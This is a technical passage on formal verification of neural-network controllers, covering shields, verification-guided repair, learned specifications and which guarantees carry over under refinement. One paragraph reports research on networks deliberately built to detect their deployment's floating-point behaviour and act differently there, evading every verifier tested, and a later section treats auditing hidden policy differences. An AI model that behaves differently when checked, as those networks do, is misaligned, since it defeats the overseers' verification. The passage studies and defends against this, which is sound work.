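Prebet and colleagues could find these mismatches because the organisers had described the task twice, in a document and in a simulator. Siboni and colleagues noticed the stalled slab because their simulator recorded whether each run reached its target thickness. Other requirements may be written down but have no counterpart in the model. Hobbs and colleagues list 11 constraints for spacecraft that work close together, including limiting fuel use, keeping enough battery charge, and pointing sensitive sensors away from the sun. Comparing this list with the docking model's state variables reveals the gap. The model has only four, two for position and two for velocity, so no property of its states can refer to fuel or sensor direction.

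Such a comparison is impossible if nobody has expressed the requirement in any form. Suppose tram tracks cross the road 10 m before the stop line, but the specification, the simulator and the tests all leave them out. A controller that stops the car on the tracks for a minute before driving up to the line passes every check in this section. Changing the controller to wait on the tracks instead of 2 m from the line does not change the verification result, and an engineer who has never seen the road would have no reason to object.

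## How the open choices are settled

When a specification permits several actions, something outside the specification determines which one is taken. At 20 m from the stop line, every acceleration from −5 to 2 m/s² complies, but the car receives a single value. That value may have been determined by a reward function, a random seed, or a line of code that breaks ties. Engineers can settle the choice at several stages between writing the requirement and running the system, and what they can guarantee depends on the stage.

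### During training

In reinforcement learning, the reward usually determines how the network behaves where the specification leaves a choice open. A reward for short journeys favours a network that brakes late, while a penalty for hard braking favours one that slows down early. When a network imitates an existing controller, the training data determine these choices, as the lookup table did for ACAS Xu.

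Training can also use verification. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) compute bounds at every training iteration on where a vehicle could be after each step. Their bounding method, CROWN, is differentiable, so the training algorithm can compute how a small change to each weight would move the bounds. Training minimises a loss that combines the distance from the bounds to the goal, their overlap with the goal and with obstacles, their volume, and how much they still change late in the run, and it needs no other reward.

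These terms are soft penalties, and Chaudhury and colleagues warn that the resulting controller may not meet the specification. Training may allow a slight overlap with an obstacle if this brings the vehicle closer to the goal. Safety therefore has to be proved after training, by checking that the finished controller's bounds miss every obstacle. In one experiment, a network steered a simple vehicle to its goal in 24 steps and passed this check. A linear controller trained in the same way avoided the obstacles in all sampled runs, but the proof failed because its bounds touched an obstacle.

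A preference can easily be given the wrong sign. The weights listed for that experiment are −15 for overlap with obstacles and 20 for overlap with the goal, which, taken literally, reward collisions and penalise arrival. This is probably a misprint, since the trained network avoids obstacles and reaches the goal, but the check would catch a real error of this kind.

The volume term settles a choice that the specification leaves open. Two networks, one trained with a large weight on volume and the other with a small one, drove almost identically, but only the first had bounds tight enough for a fast verifier to handle. Another term encouraged the bounds to stop changing near the goal. In one experiment the bounds for step 23 lay inside those for step 22, which makes the step-22 region an invariant. That region measures about 5.5 by 1 and the goal only 1 by 1, so the proof shows that the vehicle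 stays near the goal but not necessarily in it.

### At run time

A shield leaves the network as it is and checks each action before the plant receives it. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, give the standard rule, which amounts to:

```
P := permitted set for the current state
if the proposed action is in P:  use it
otherwise:                       use some action from P
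```

If P comes from the most permissive safe controller, the shield intervenes only when it has to. But the last line doesn't specify which permitted action to use as the replacement. Corsi and colleagues choose the one closest to the proposed action, and note that this is a heuristic that doesn't guarantee good long-run behaviour. How to choose the best replacement is still an open problem.

Suppose the car is 16 m from the stop line at 10 m/s, and a faulty network always proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s². The permitted accelerations range from −5 to 0.87 m/s², so a shield has to replace the first proposal. One shield uses the nearest permitted acceleration, and another always brakes fully.

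| Time of decision | Nearest permitted action (m/s²) | Full braking as replacement (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.87 | −5 |
| 0.5 s | −5 | 2 (network's own choice) |
| 1 to 2.5 s | −5 | −5 |
| 3 s | Already stopped | 2 (network's own choice) |
| 3.5 s | Already stopped | −5 |
| Final position | At the line | 5 cm before the line |

Passengers would dislike the ride under either shield. The first speeds the car up slightly and then has to brake fully all the way to the line. The second brakes at once, which leaves enough room to allow the network's next proposal, so the car lurches forward before braking again. It also sets off once more after stopping.

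Both shields stay inside the envelope, so the envelope's safety proof covers both, and engineers can change the replacement rule without a new proof. For example, they might prefer smooth braking or a replacement that still makes progress towards the line.

The rule can still affect safety when an assumption of the proof fails. On the wet road from the earlier example, the first shield lets the car cross the line by more than 7 m. With the second, the car crosses by about 0.7 m, provided it keeps braking after leaving the states the shield covers.

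"Nearest" also depends on the units. The robot that Corsi and colleagues simulate has a speed between −0.4 and 0.4 and a turn rate between −4 and 4. If the shield measures distance with these raw numbers, switching from full speed forwards to full speed backwards is a change of 0.8, so the shield would choose that over a slightly sharper turn that changes the turn rate by 1. If an obstacle lies straight ahead, equally sharp turns to the left and right may be equally near, so the shield also needs a rule for ties.

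### Safety requirements that change during operation

An ordinary shield is built for one safety requirement, but a robot in unknown surroundings discovers new obstacles as it moves. Computing a new shield after each discovery is slow, and preparing one for every arrangement of obstacles is infeasible. A 20-by-20 grid has 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements, because each of its 400 cells may be blocked or free.

Corsi and colleagues instead consider each possible blocked cell separately and compute in advance the actions permitted in each state, which takes 400 computations. When the robot sees several blocked cells, the shield allows only the actions permitted for all of them.

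This intersection may be empty. For example, a robot that cannot stop may be approaching a fork. If only one branch is blocked, it can take the other, but if both are blocked, no action satisfies both requirements. The algorithm then removes the fork from the safe states and rules out every earlier action that could lead there. It repeats this until each remaining state has a permitted action.

The table shows how long the preparation took on a personal computer. A finer grid has smaller steps in position and heading.

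| Grid | Modelling the robot | Preparing the permitted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| Medium | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| Fine | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

While the robot was moving, each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, which was up to five times faster than computing a new shield. That may still be too slow, because the simulated robot makes a decision every 0.1 seconds.

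The grid also makes the shield somewhat less permissive. As with input–output properties, a permitted action has to be safe for the worst state in a cell, so the shield may overrule actions that would be harmless in the cell's other states. The shield is therefore as permissive as possible only for the grid model. A finer grid reduces unnecessary interventions but takes longer to compute.

Changing shields while the robot moves creates another difficulty, because the old shield might allow an action that leads to a state from which the new one cannot keep the robot safe. Corsi and colleagues have each shield treat everything beyond the robot's field of view as an obstacle, so the robot can always stay safe within the area it has already seen. If the next shield does not cover the robot's current state, the robot keeps using the old one until a later shield covers its state. The proof holds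 only if all obstacles stay where they are. It also doesn't show that the robot will make progress, and in simulations the robot sometimes got stuck.

### After training

Engineers can also repair the controller itself when verification fails. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, by Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), describes ReachECO, a method that returns either a controller with a safety certificate or "unknown". ReachECO works on controllers that round their inputs to a grid and choose one action per cell. The learned controllers in the experiments can run as logic circuits, and a repair adds a small circuit that changes the action only in selected cells.

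ReachECO follows the closed loop forwards from the initial states. If it reaches an unsafe state, it searches for a different action. If none avoids the unsafe state, it goes back one decision and tries again.

Suppose a controller can choose full braking, constant speed or full acceleration, and always keeps the car at a constant 10 m/s. It makes decisions when the car is 16 m, 11 m, 6 m and 1 m from the line, and the car crosses the line after the last decision.

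- At 1 m, the car crosses the line within half a second even under full braking. ReachECO records this state as lost and goes back one decision.
- At 6 m, it needs an action that leads to two safe steps. Full braking gives only one, so this state is lost too.
- At 11 m, it needs three safe steps, and full braking provides them. The repair therefore changes the action at 11 m.

The analysis then continues forward with the repaired controller, because the change might cause a new problem later. Repairs can also conflict, because the controller can have only one action per cell and two states in the same cell may need turns in opposite directions. A solver therefore looks for a set of actions that satisfies all the repairs and, among the solutions it finds, prefers one close to the original controller. If there is no solution, ReachECO goes further back.

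If ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the initial states becomes unsafe within the chosen number of decisions. This guarantee extends to any number of decisions if the set of reachable states has stopped growing. Kresse and colleagues also prove that the method always terminates if there are finitely many cells, actions and decisions and the solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists.

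ReachECO's completeness result guarantees that it finds a repair if one exists, provided that the repair uses the same cells and available actions and passes the verifier's approximate analysis. The search must also try every action, or at least those that the successful controller would take. A safe controller may therefore still exist when the result is "unknown", and a finer grid, a tighter analysis or one more candidate action might be enough to find it.

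The choice of candidate actions matters because trying every action takes too much computation in long searches. In the cruise control study, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for an unlimited time. Given the states from which a crash is unavoidable, it took about 2 seconds and changed 8% of the policy on average. Without them, and with full braking as the only candidate, it took 19 seconds and changed 13%. Retraining similar controllers on their counterexamples also led to a proof, but changed 97% of the policy.

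Kresse and colleagues also repaired three controllers for the docking task, trained with different random seeds. Before repair, two were safe in every simulation from the initial states that the certificate had to cover, while the third was safe in only 76%. The repair changed 5 cells in the first controller, none in the second and 3,309 in the third, less than 0.001% of all cells. The second controller received a certificate without any changes, yet about 4% of its simulated runs from a circle 130 m away were unsafe, because the certificate does not cover those starting positions.

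A third study involved a car steering between obstacles. The original controller had no unsafe run in 1,000 simulations, but verification failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. Some of those cells hardly ever occurred in the simulations. They may represent rare dangers, or the analysis may have been too coarse to show that the original actions were harmless. If the analysis was too coarse, the repair replaced permitted actions to make the proof work. All three systems have few state variables, and scaling to larger ones is the main open challenge.

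### Before the plant is known

All these methods need a plant model. *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) postpones the choice until the plant model is supplied. It constructs a controller from the specification alone and attaches a condition on the plant, called a prophecy, to each possible output.

In one small example, the controller must match the plant's output, true or false, until the environment ends this requirement. It must choose before it observes the plant's output, so no single choice is right for every plant. The universal controller therefore includes both choices: it may output true if the plant is about to output true, and false if the plant is about to output false. Once the plant model is available, an algorithm checks which condition holds and fixes the output. For safety specifications, the universal controller includes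 every controller that is correct for any given plant.

The exact conditions are hard to compute and read, so *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies*, by Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025), presents a method that learns simpler ones from example plants. One controller in the paper assigns tasks to two processors and must never give a task to a busy one. The method learned from a single example plant to allow an assignment if the processor does not signal that it is busy.

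That condition fails on a plant whose processors signal "busy" only once they are overloaded. A learned condition is no guarantee by itself, so the method checks the finished controller against each new plant. Here the check fails, and the method learns a new condition that allows an assignment to a processor only if no overload in the next step could come from that processor.

When both processors are free, the specification doesn't say which should get the task. The algorithm tries the possible outputs in the order the program lists them and takes the first whose condition holds. This order doesn't matter if the processors are identical, but if one uses more power, it affects energy use.

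The learned conditions are short and can carry over to larger plants. Conditions learned on a 2 by 2 grid worked for a robot on much larger grids, where the method was more than ten times as fast as the alternatives. Both papers use finite models with logical signals, though, and neither applies the approach to neural networks.

### Before the specification is fixed

A requirement in English may have several formal readings. For example, "after the blue region, stay out of the purple region" could mean that a vehicle must visit blue and never enter purple afterwards. It could also mean that the vehicle must avoid purple only if it has visited blue, so a vehicle that never visits blue complies. A controller that satisfies both readings is correct whichever one the user meant.

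*NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) automates this idea. A language model translates each requirement ten times into linear temporal logic, a language for properties of whole runs. The program groups translations that mean the same and combines the k largest groups with "and". A synthesis tool then tries to construct a controller that satisfies the combined formula. If the readings contradict each other, or the tool finds no controller for another reason, the system does not issue one.

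To choose k, Bayat and Jungers use examples for which they know the intended formula. An example counts as an error if the system issues a controller and the combined formula does not imply the intended one. When the system declines, the error is 0. For a chosen risk level α and n examples, k is the smallest number with

(total errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 300 examples and α = 0.15, the average error may be at most 14.7%. If no k meets the condition, the system always declines.

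The guarantee is that the system issues a controller that violates the user's intention with probability at most α. It assumes that new requirements statistically resemble the examples, so it may fail for users who phrase their requirements differently. Because α bounds the joint probability of issuing a controller and getting it wrong, a system that never issues one meets the bound for any α, and the share of wrong controllers among those issued can exceed α.

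Bayat and Jungers tested the method on 826 specifications for a vehicle moving between coloured regions. The last column of the table shows the measured risk divided by the share of controllers issued.

| Method | Measured risk | Controllers issued | Risk per issued controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single translation | 22.68% | 88.54% | 25.6% |
| NL2RCtrl, α = 0.25 | 22.89% | 89.54% | 25.6% |
| NL2RCtrl, α = 0.20 | 16.40% | 86.33% | 19.0% |
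| NL2RCtrl, α = 0.15 | 13.49% | 84.55% | 16.0% |
| NL2RCtrl, α = 0.10 | 0% | 0% | – |

At α = 0.15, the method combined up to three readings. Compared with a single translation, it cut the risk by about nine percentage points and reduced the share of requirements that received a controller by four percentage points. Most refusals have little to do with ambiguity, since the synthesis tool produced controllers for only 88.1% of formulas even when given the intended ones. The measured risk may overstate the number of wrong controllers, because a controller can satisfy the user's intention even if the combined formula does not imply that intention.

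At α = 0.10, the system declined every request. Combining more readings could not lower the risk enough, because the intended meaning was sometimes missing from all ten translations. Even with all readings combined, the formula was satisfiable and implied the intended one for only 82% of the requirements. If the user in the example wanted the vehicle to stay out of purple from the start, a controller that satisfies both readings may still drive through purple on its way to blue.

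## Which guarantees survive an open specification

When a specification leaves a choice open, training, a shield, a repair or a tie-breaking rule can each settle it differently. Only some guarantees hold however the choice is made. One can identify them by comparing the runs the specification allows with those the controller produces.

### Requirements on single runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set of its possible runs. A requirement on individual runs is the set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in that set.

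Any requirement of this kind that holds for the specification also holds for a controller that refines it. Let C be the controller's runs, S the runs the specification allows, and R the runs that meet the requirement. Refinement means that C ⊆ S, and the proof about the specification shows that S ⊆ R, so C ⊆ R.

VerSAILLE's theorem applies this argument to networks that stay inside an envelope. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (2024) splits the proof of C ⊆ S for a whole closed loop into two parts, showing that the new controller refines the old one and that the new plant refines the old plant after the new controller has acted. If engineers install a computer that decides at least every 0.25 s instead of every 0.5 s, the stop-line guarantee carries over because the old model already allows these shorter cycles. The guarantee does not carry over to the wet road, where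 the car moves in ways that the old model does not allow.

### Controllers that get stuck

The proof has a loophole, because a controller with no runs satisfies every requirement. Its set of runs is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set. As Prebet and Platzer (2026) explain in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, a failed test in a hybrid program aborts the run, so such a controller is easy to write.

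If the earlier stop-line controller has no braking branch, a car that starts 20 m from the line at 10 m/s accelerates once at 2 m/s² and is then 14.75 m from the line at 11 m/s. The test then fails and the run ends. Every run of this program is safe, but a real car would keep moving. The program also satisfies "every run that continues forever reaches the line", because no run continues forever.

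Clarkson and Schneider avoid this by requiring every system to have at least one run and every run to be infinite. If a run ends, they repeat its final state forever. The faulty program then has a run in which the car stays 14.75 m from the line with its speed still at 11 m/s. The specification allows no such run, so the refinement proof fails and reveals the missing branch.

A progress property therefore carries over only if the controller has an action in every state it reaches. A network always returns an action, but a shield's permitted set may be empty. Time also has to advance. The stop-line program allows a cycle to last zero seconds, so in some runs the controller makes infinitely many decisions at the same instant. A progress proof has to exclude these runs, for example by setting a minimum cycle time.

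### Two controllers at the same stop line

Two cars start 20 m from the line at 10 m/s, and their controllers decide every half second. The first controller always brakes fully, and the second uses the largest permitted acceleration.

| Time (s) | First car: distance (m) | First car: speed (m/s) | Second car: distance (m) | Second car: speed (m/s) | Second car: chosen acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
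| 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 15.63 | 7.5 | 14.75 | 11 | −2.45 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 5 | 9.56 | 9.78 | −5 |
| 1.5 | 10.63 | 2.5 | 5.29 | 7.28 | −5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 2.28 | 4.78 | −5 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 0.52 | 2.28 | −5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both controllers stay inside the envelope, so neither car crosses the line. The first car stops 10 m short, and the second stops at the line. The second controller therefore satisfies "reaches the line", but the envelope doesn't guarantee this property because it also allows the first car's run.

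Even the second controller needs precise arithmetic to keep the car from crossing the line. At 0.5 s, it sets an acceleration of −2.449 m/s² to three decimal places. If the computer rounded this to −2.4, the car would cross the line by 5 cm. The controller would then have left the envelope, and the safety guarantee would no longer apply either.

### Claims that something remains possible

The envelope satisfies a weaker claim, that a car starting from 20 m can reach the line, because at least one permitted run gets there. The first controller doesn't satisfy this claim, since its only run stops at 10 m. Because refinement removes runs, it may remove those that made a possibility claim true.

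The logic used for envelopes has the box [α]φ for claims about all runs of α. *Forward Invariant Cuts to Simplify Proofs of Safety* (2015) also describes ⟨α⟩φ, which means that φ holds after some run of α. Claims about all runs carry over from the specification to a conforming controller, while claims about some run carry over from the controller to the specification. For example, if one conforming controller reaches the line, the specification allows it.

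A statement containing "can" is not always a possibility claim of this kind. "The car can still stop before the line" is the envelope's invariant, a condition on each state. Every conforming controller satisfies it, so a passenger who pulls an emergency brake can rely on it. However, it describes what the brakes could do, not what the controller will do.

### Claims that compare runs

Some requirements cannot be checked one run at a time. One example from Clarkson and Schneider is a limit on the mean response time over all runs. Such requirements belong to the class they call hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the system's complete set of runs is one of those sets.

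Suppose a specification allows only the two runs in the table, and the average stopping time must be at most 2.5 s. The car stops in 2 s in the first run and 2.96 s in the second, an average of 2.48 s, so the specification meets the limit. A controller that always produces the second run refines the specification but exceeds the limit.

Secrecy can fail in the same way. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. An observer who sees a 1 cannot rule out either value of the secret. But a system that always outputs the secret bit refines this one, and it reveals the secret. Security researchers call this the refinement paradox. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, still describes refining secure systems as an old and difficult problem.

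A neural controller could have the same fault. A delivery car's network might receive the value of the cargo as an input. At 20 m, the envelope permits accelerations from −5 to 2 m/s² whatever the car carries. A network that brakes at 3 m/s² with valuable cargo and at 2 m/s² otherwise stays inside the envelope, but a thief at the roadside can tell from the braking which cars carry valuable cargo.

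The envelope doesn't ensure fairness or smoothness either. It permits the same accelerations whoever is waiting to cross the road, but a network that stays within the envelope can still brake early for some people and late for others. The permitted accelerations are also nearly the same at 16 m and 16.01 m, but the network can brake fully at one distance and accelerate at the other.

Clarkson and Schneider show that a comparison always carries over from a specification to its refinements if it stays true when runs are removed. They call such comparisons subset-closed. A refinement only removes runs, so any subset-closed comparison that holds for the specification also holds for the refinement. Any other comparison holds for some system but fails for one of that system's refinements.

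Two definitions of secrecy show the difference:

- **Observational determinism** requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. Removing runs cannot create a pair that violates this, so refinements inherit it.
- **Generalized noninterference** requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the publicly visible events of the second. A refinement may remove the third run, so this definition does not carry over.

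More generally, a comparison carries over if every violation can be proved with a finite set of partial runs. Global robustness, which limits how much a network's outputs may differ for similar inputs, meets this condition because two evaluations can refute it. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) treats both robustness and fairness as hyperproperties, with each evaluation of the network as a run.

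However, an open specification often fails to satisfy these comparisons. The envelope permits accelerations of both −5 and 2 m/s² at 20 m, so it does not guarantee that two cars in the same state choose accelerations within 1 m/s² of each other. If it did, the guarantee would carry over to every conforming controller. A specification has to leave less freedom than the comparison allows, and it can do this by requiring conformance within a bound. If the Segway's reference controller gives the same output for two inputs, the outputs of any network that conforms within 0.085 differ by at most 0.17.

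In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan deals with the paradox by changing the definition of refinement. His model tracks every value a hidden variable could still have, given what an observer has seen. A program counts as a refinement only if the observer remains at least as ignorant as before. If the observer initially thinks the cargo could be either valuable or ordinary, the leaky network reduces these two possibilities to one, so it is not a refinement in Morgan's sense. Engineers could also leave the cargo's value out of the inputs to the delivery car's network, but other inputs, such as the car's weight, might still reveal it.

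### Changing the network

A guarantee for every conforming controller holds whatever a network's weights are, as long as the network conforms. Retraining, compression and a change of numerical precision can all affect whether it conforms and whether it has properties that the specification does not imply, such as reaching the line, so engineers have to check both again.

Engineers can sometimes verify a whole range of weights before retraining a network. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025) compute a connected region of weights in which every network satisfies the specification. If an update leaves the region, their method moves the weights back into it, so the guarantee holds regardless of the data or training algorithm. They tested the method on continual learning and on fine-tuning foundation models, not on controllers.

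The earlier toy car shows how this could work for a controller. Its network sets the velocity to −k × max(0, p − 1) every half second, and the position p must stay positive. From a position beyond 1, the next position is

p − 0.5k(p − 1).

This is positive for every such p exactly when k is at most 2. An update from k = 1 to k = 1.7 is therefore safe without a new check, and an update to k = 3 could be moved back to 2. But a controller in a region certified for safety may still fail to make progress. At k = 0 the car never moves, and at negative values it drives away from its goal.

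Compression also produces a new network. The comparison method of Xiang and Shao can transfer a result if the original network satisfied the property with enough margin. Otherwise, engineers need a new check but may be able to reuse parts of the old one. *MUC-G4* (2025) starts from minimal unsatisfiable cores, which are small sets of constraints that were enough to rule out a violation in the original network. The corresponding constraints often still rule out a violation after the weights are pruned or rounded, but the verifier has to confirm this.

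Numerical precision can change a network's behaviour even if its weights stay the same. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that the rounding left out of most proofs depends on where the network runs. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The result also depends on the order of operations, which may vary between runs on parallel hardware. Szász and colleagues built classifiers that detect such differences and change their behaviour in a particular deployment environment. Every verifier they tested failed to account for this.

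Those networks were designed to deceive, and rounding normally has a much smaller effect, as in Attala's tests of the Segway network. Engineers can allow for ordinary rounding by checking the network against a slightly narrower envelope. A shield protects better against networks designed to deceive, because it checks the number the deployed network actually produced.

### Equally good training runs

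Engineers who retrain a network on the same data may get one that scores just as well but behaves differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. For image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, they trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary details such as the random seed. The models performed equally well on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests. A mismatch between the training data and the application would not explain these differences by itself, because it should have made all the models fail in the same way.

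Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compared controllers using a method that can determine exactly whether two behave identically. They trained 100 networks to drive a simulated taxi, using the same expert data but a different seed for each. The taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. A model checker found that 82 networks behaved identically and always succeeded, while the other 18 sometimes or always failed.

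The researchers then took five of the 82 and required more jobs than the expert had been asked to complete. The table shows the probability of completing all the jobs.

| Controller | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Network 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
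| Network 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any action chosen by one of the five, best case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original property did not distinguish between the five networks, but by the seventh job their chances of success ranged from 0 to 1. The last row shows only that it is possible to complete all ten jobs by choosing well among the networks' actions. Each network refines the permissive controller that allows all of these actions, but none of them completes all ten jobs.

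Results from physical robots are noisier. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares robot-arm controllers trained on the same demonstrations with different seeds. In one comparison, both controllers usually missed the ball on their first grasp. One recovered and reached it in 7 of 10 episodes, the other in 2 of 20. But two tests of the same trained controller also differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10, so chance explains part of such gaps.

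Testing may not reveal which of many equally good controllers has been deployed. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, construct a task in which the system enters one of M branches at random. Each of M possible controllers behaves unusually on a different branch, and all earn the same reward. An auditor can ask what the deployed controller would do in any state, but each answer reveals only whether the controller behaves unusually on that state's branch. With 1,000 branches, 100 questions identify the controller with at most 10.1% probability, and reaching 99% takes at least 989 questions.

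Shihab and colleagues built this example to be hard, and they stress that auditing can be easy if each answer reveals more. Their bound does not apply to a verifier that can inspect the weights. If the unusual action is permitted on every branch, a proof for the specification covers all 1,000 controllers, so there is no need to identify which one is running.

### Are shared guarantees too weak?

A critic could object that such a proof establishes very little. Passengers want to arrive and have a comfortable ride, and both depend on the particular network.

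The guarantee is still useful because networks change. After retraining, engineers can reuse the proof about the plant and check only that the new network conforms, instead of analysing the whole closed loop again. That check can fail or take hours, as it did for most of the aircraft networks that Teuber and colleagues examined.

Designers can also strengthen the shared guarantee by narrowing the specification. Suppose they add a rule to the stop-line envelope that the car must accelerate at 0.5 m/s² or more whenever it is more than 1 m from the line and slower than 0.5 m/s. This minimum is always safe under those conditions, because a car that accelerates at that rate for half a second and then brakes fully travels less than 0.4 m.

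If decisions come exactly every half second, the car now moves at least 2.5 cm closer to the line with each decision until it is within 1 m. A car at 0.5 m/s travels that far even if it brakes fully, and a slower car has to accelerate and travels further. Every conforming controller therefore brings the car from 20 m to within 1 m of the line in at most 760 decisions, or just over six minutes, and the controller that always brakes no longer conforms.

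The narrower specification also rules out some sensible behaviour. A car that waits 5 m from the line because another car is in front of it would violate the new rule. To permit this, the designer would have to include the other car in the specification.
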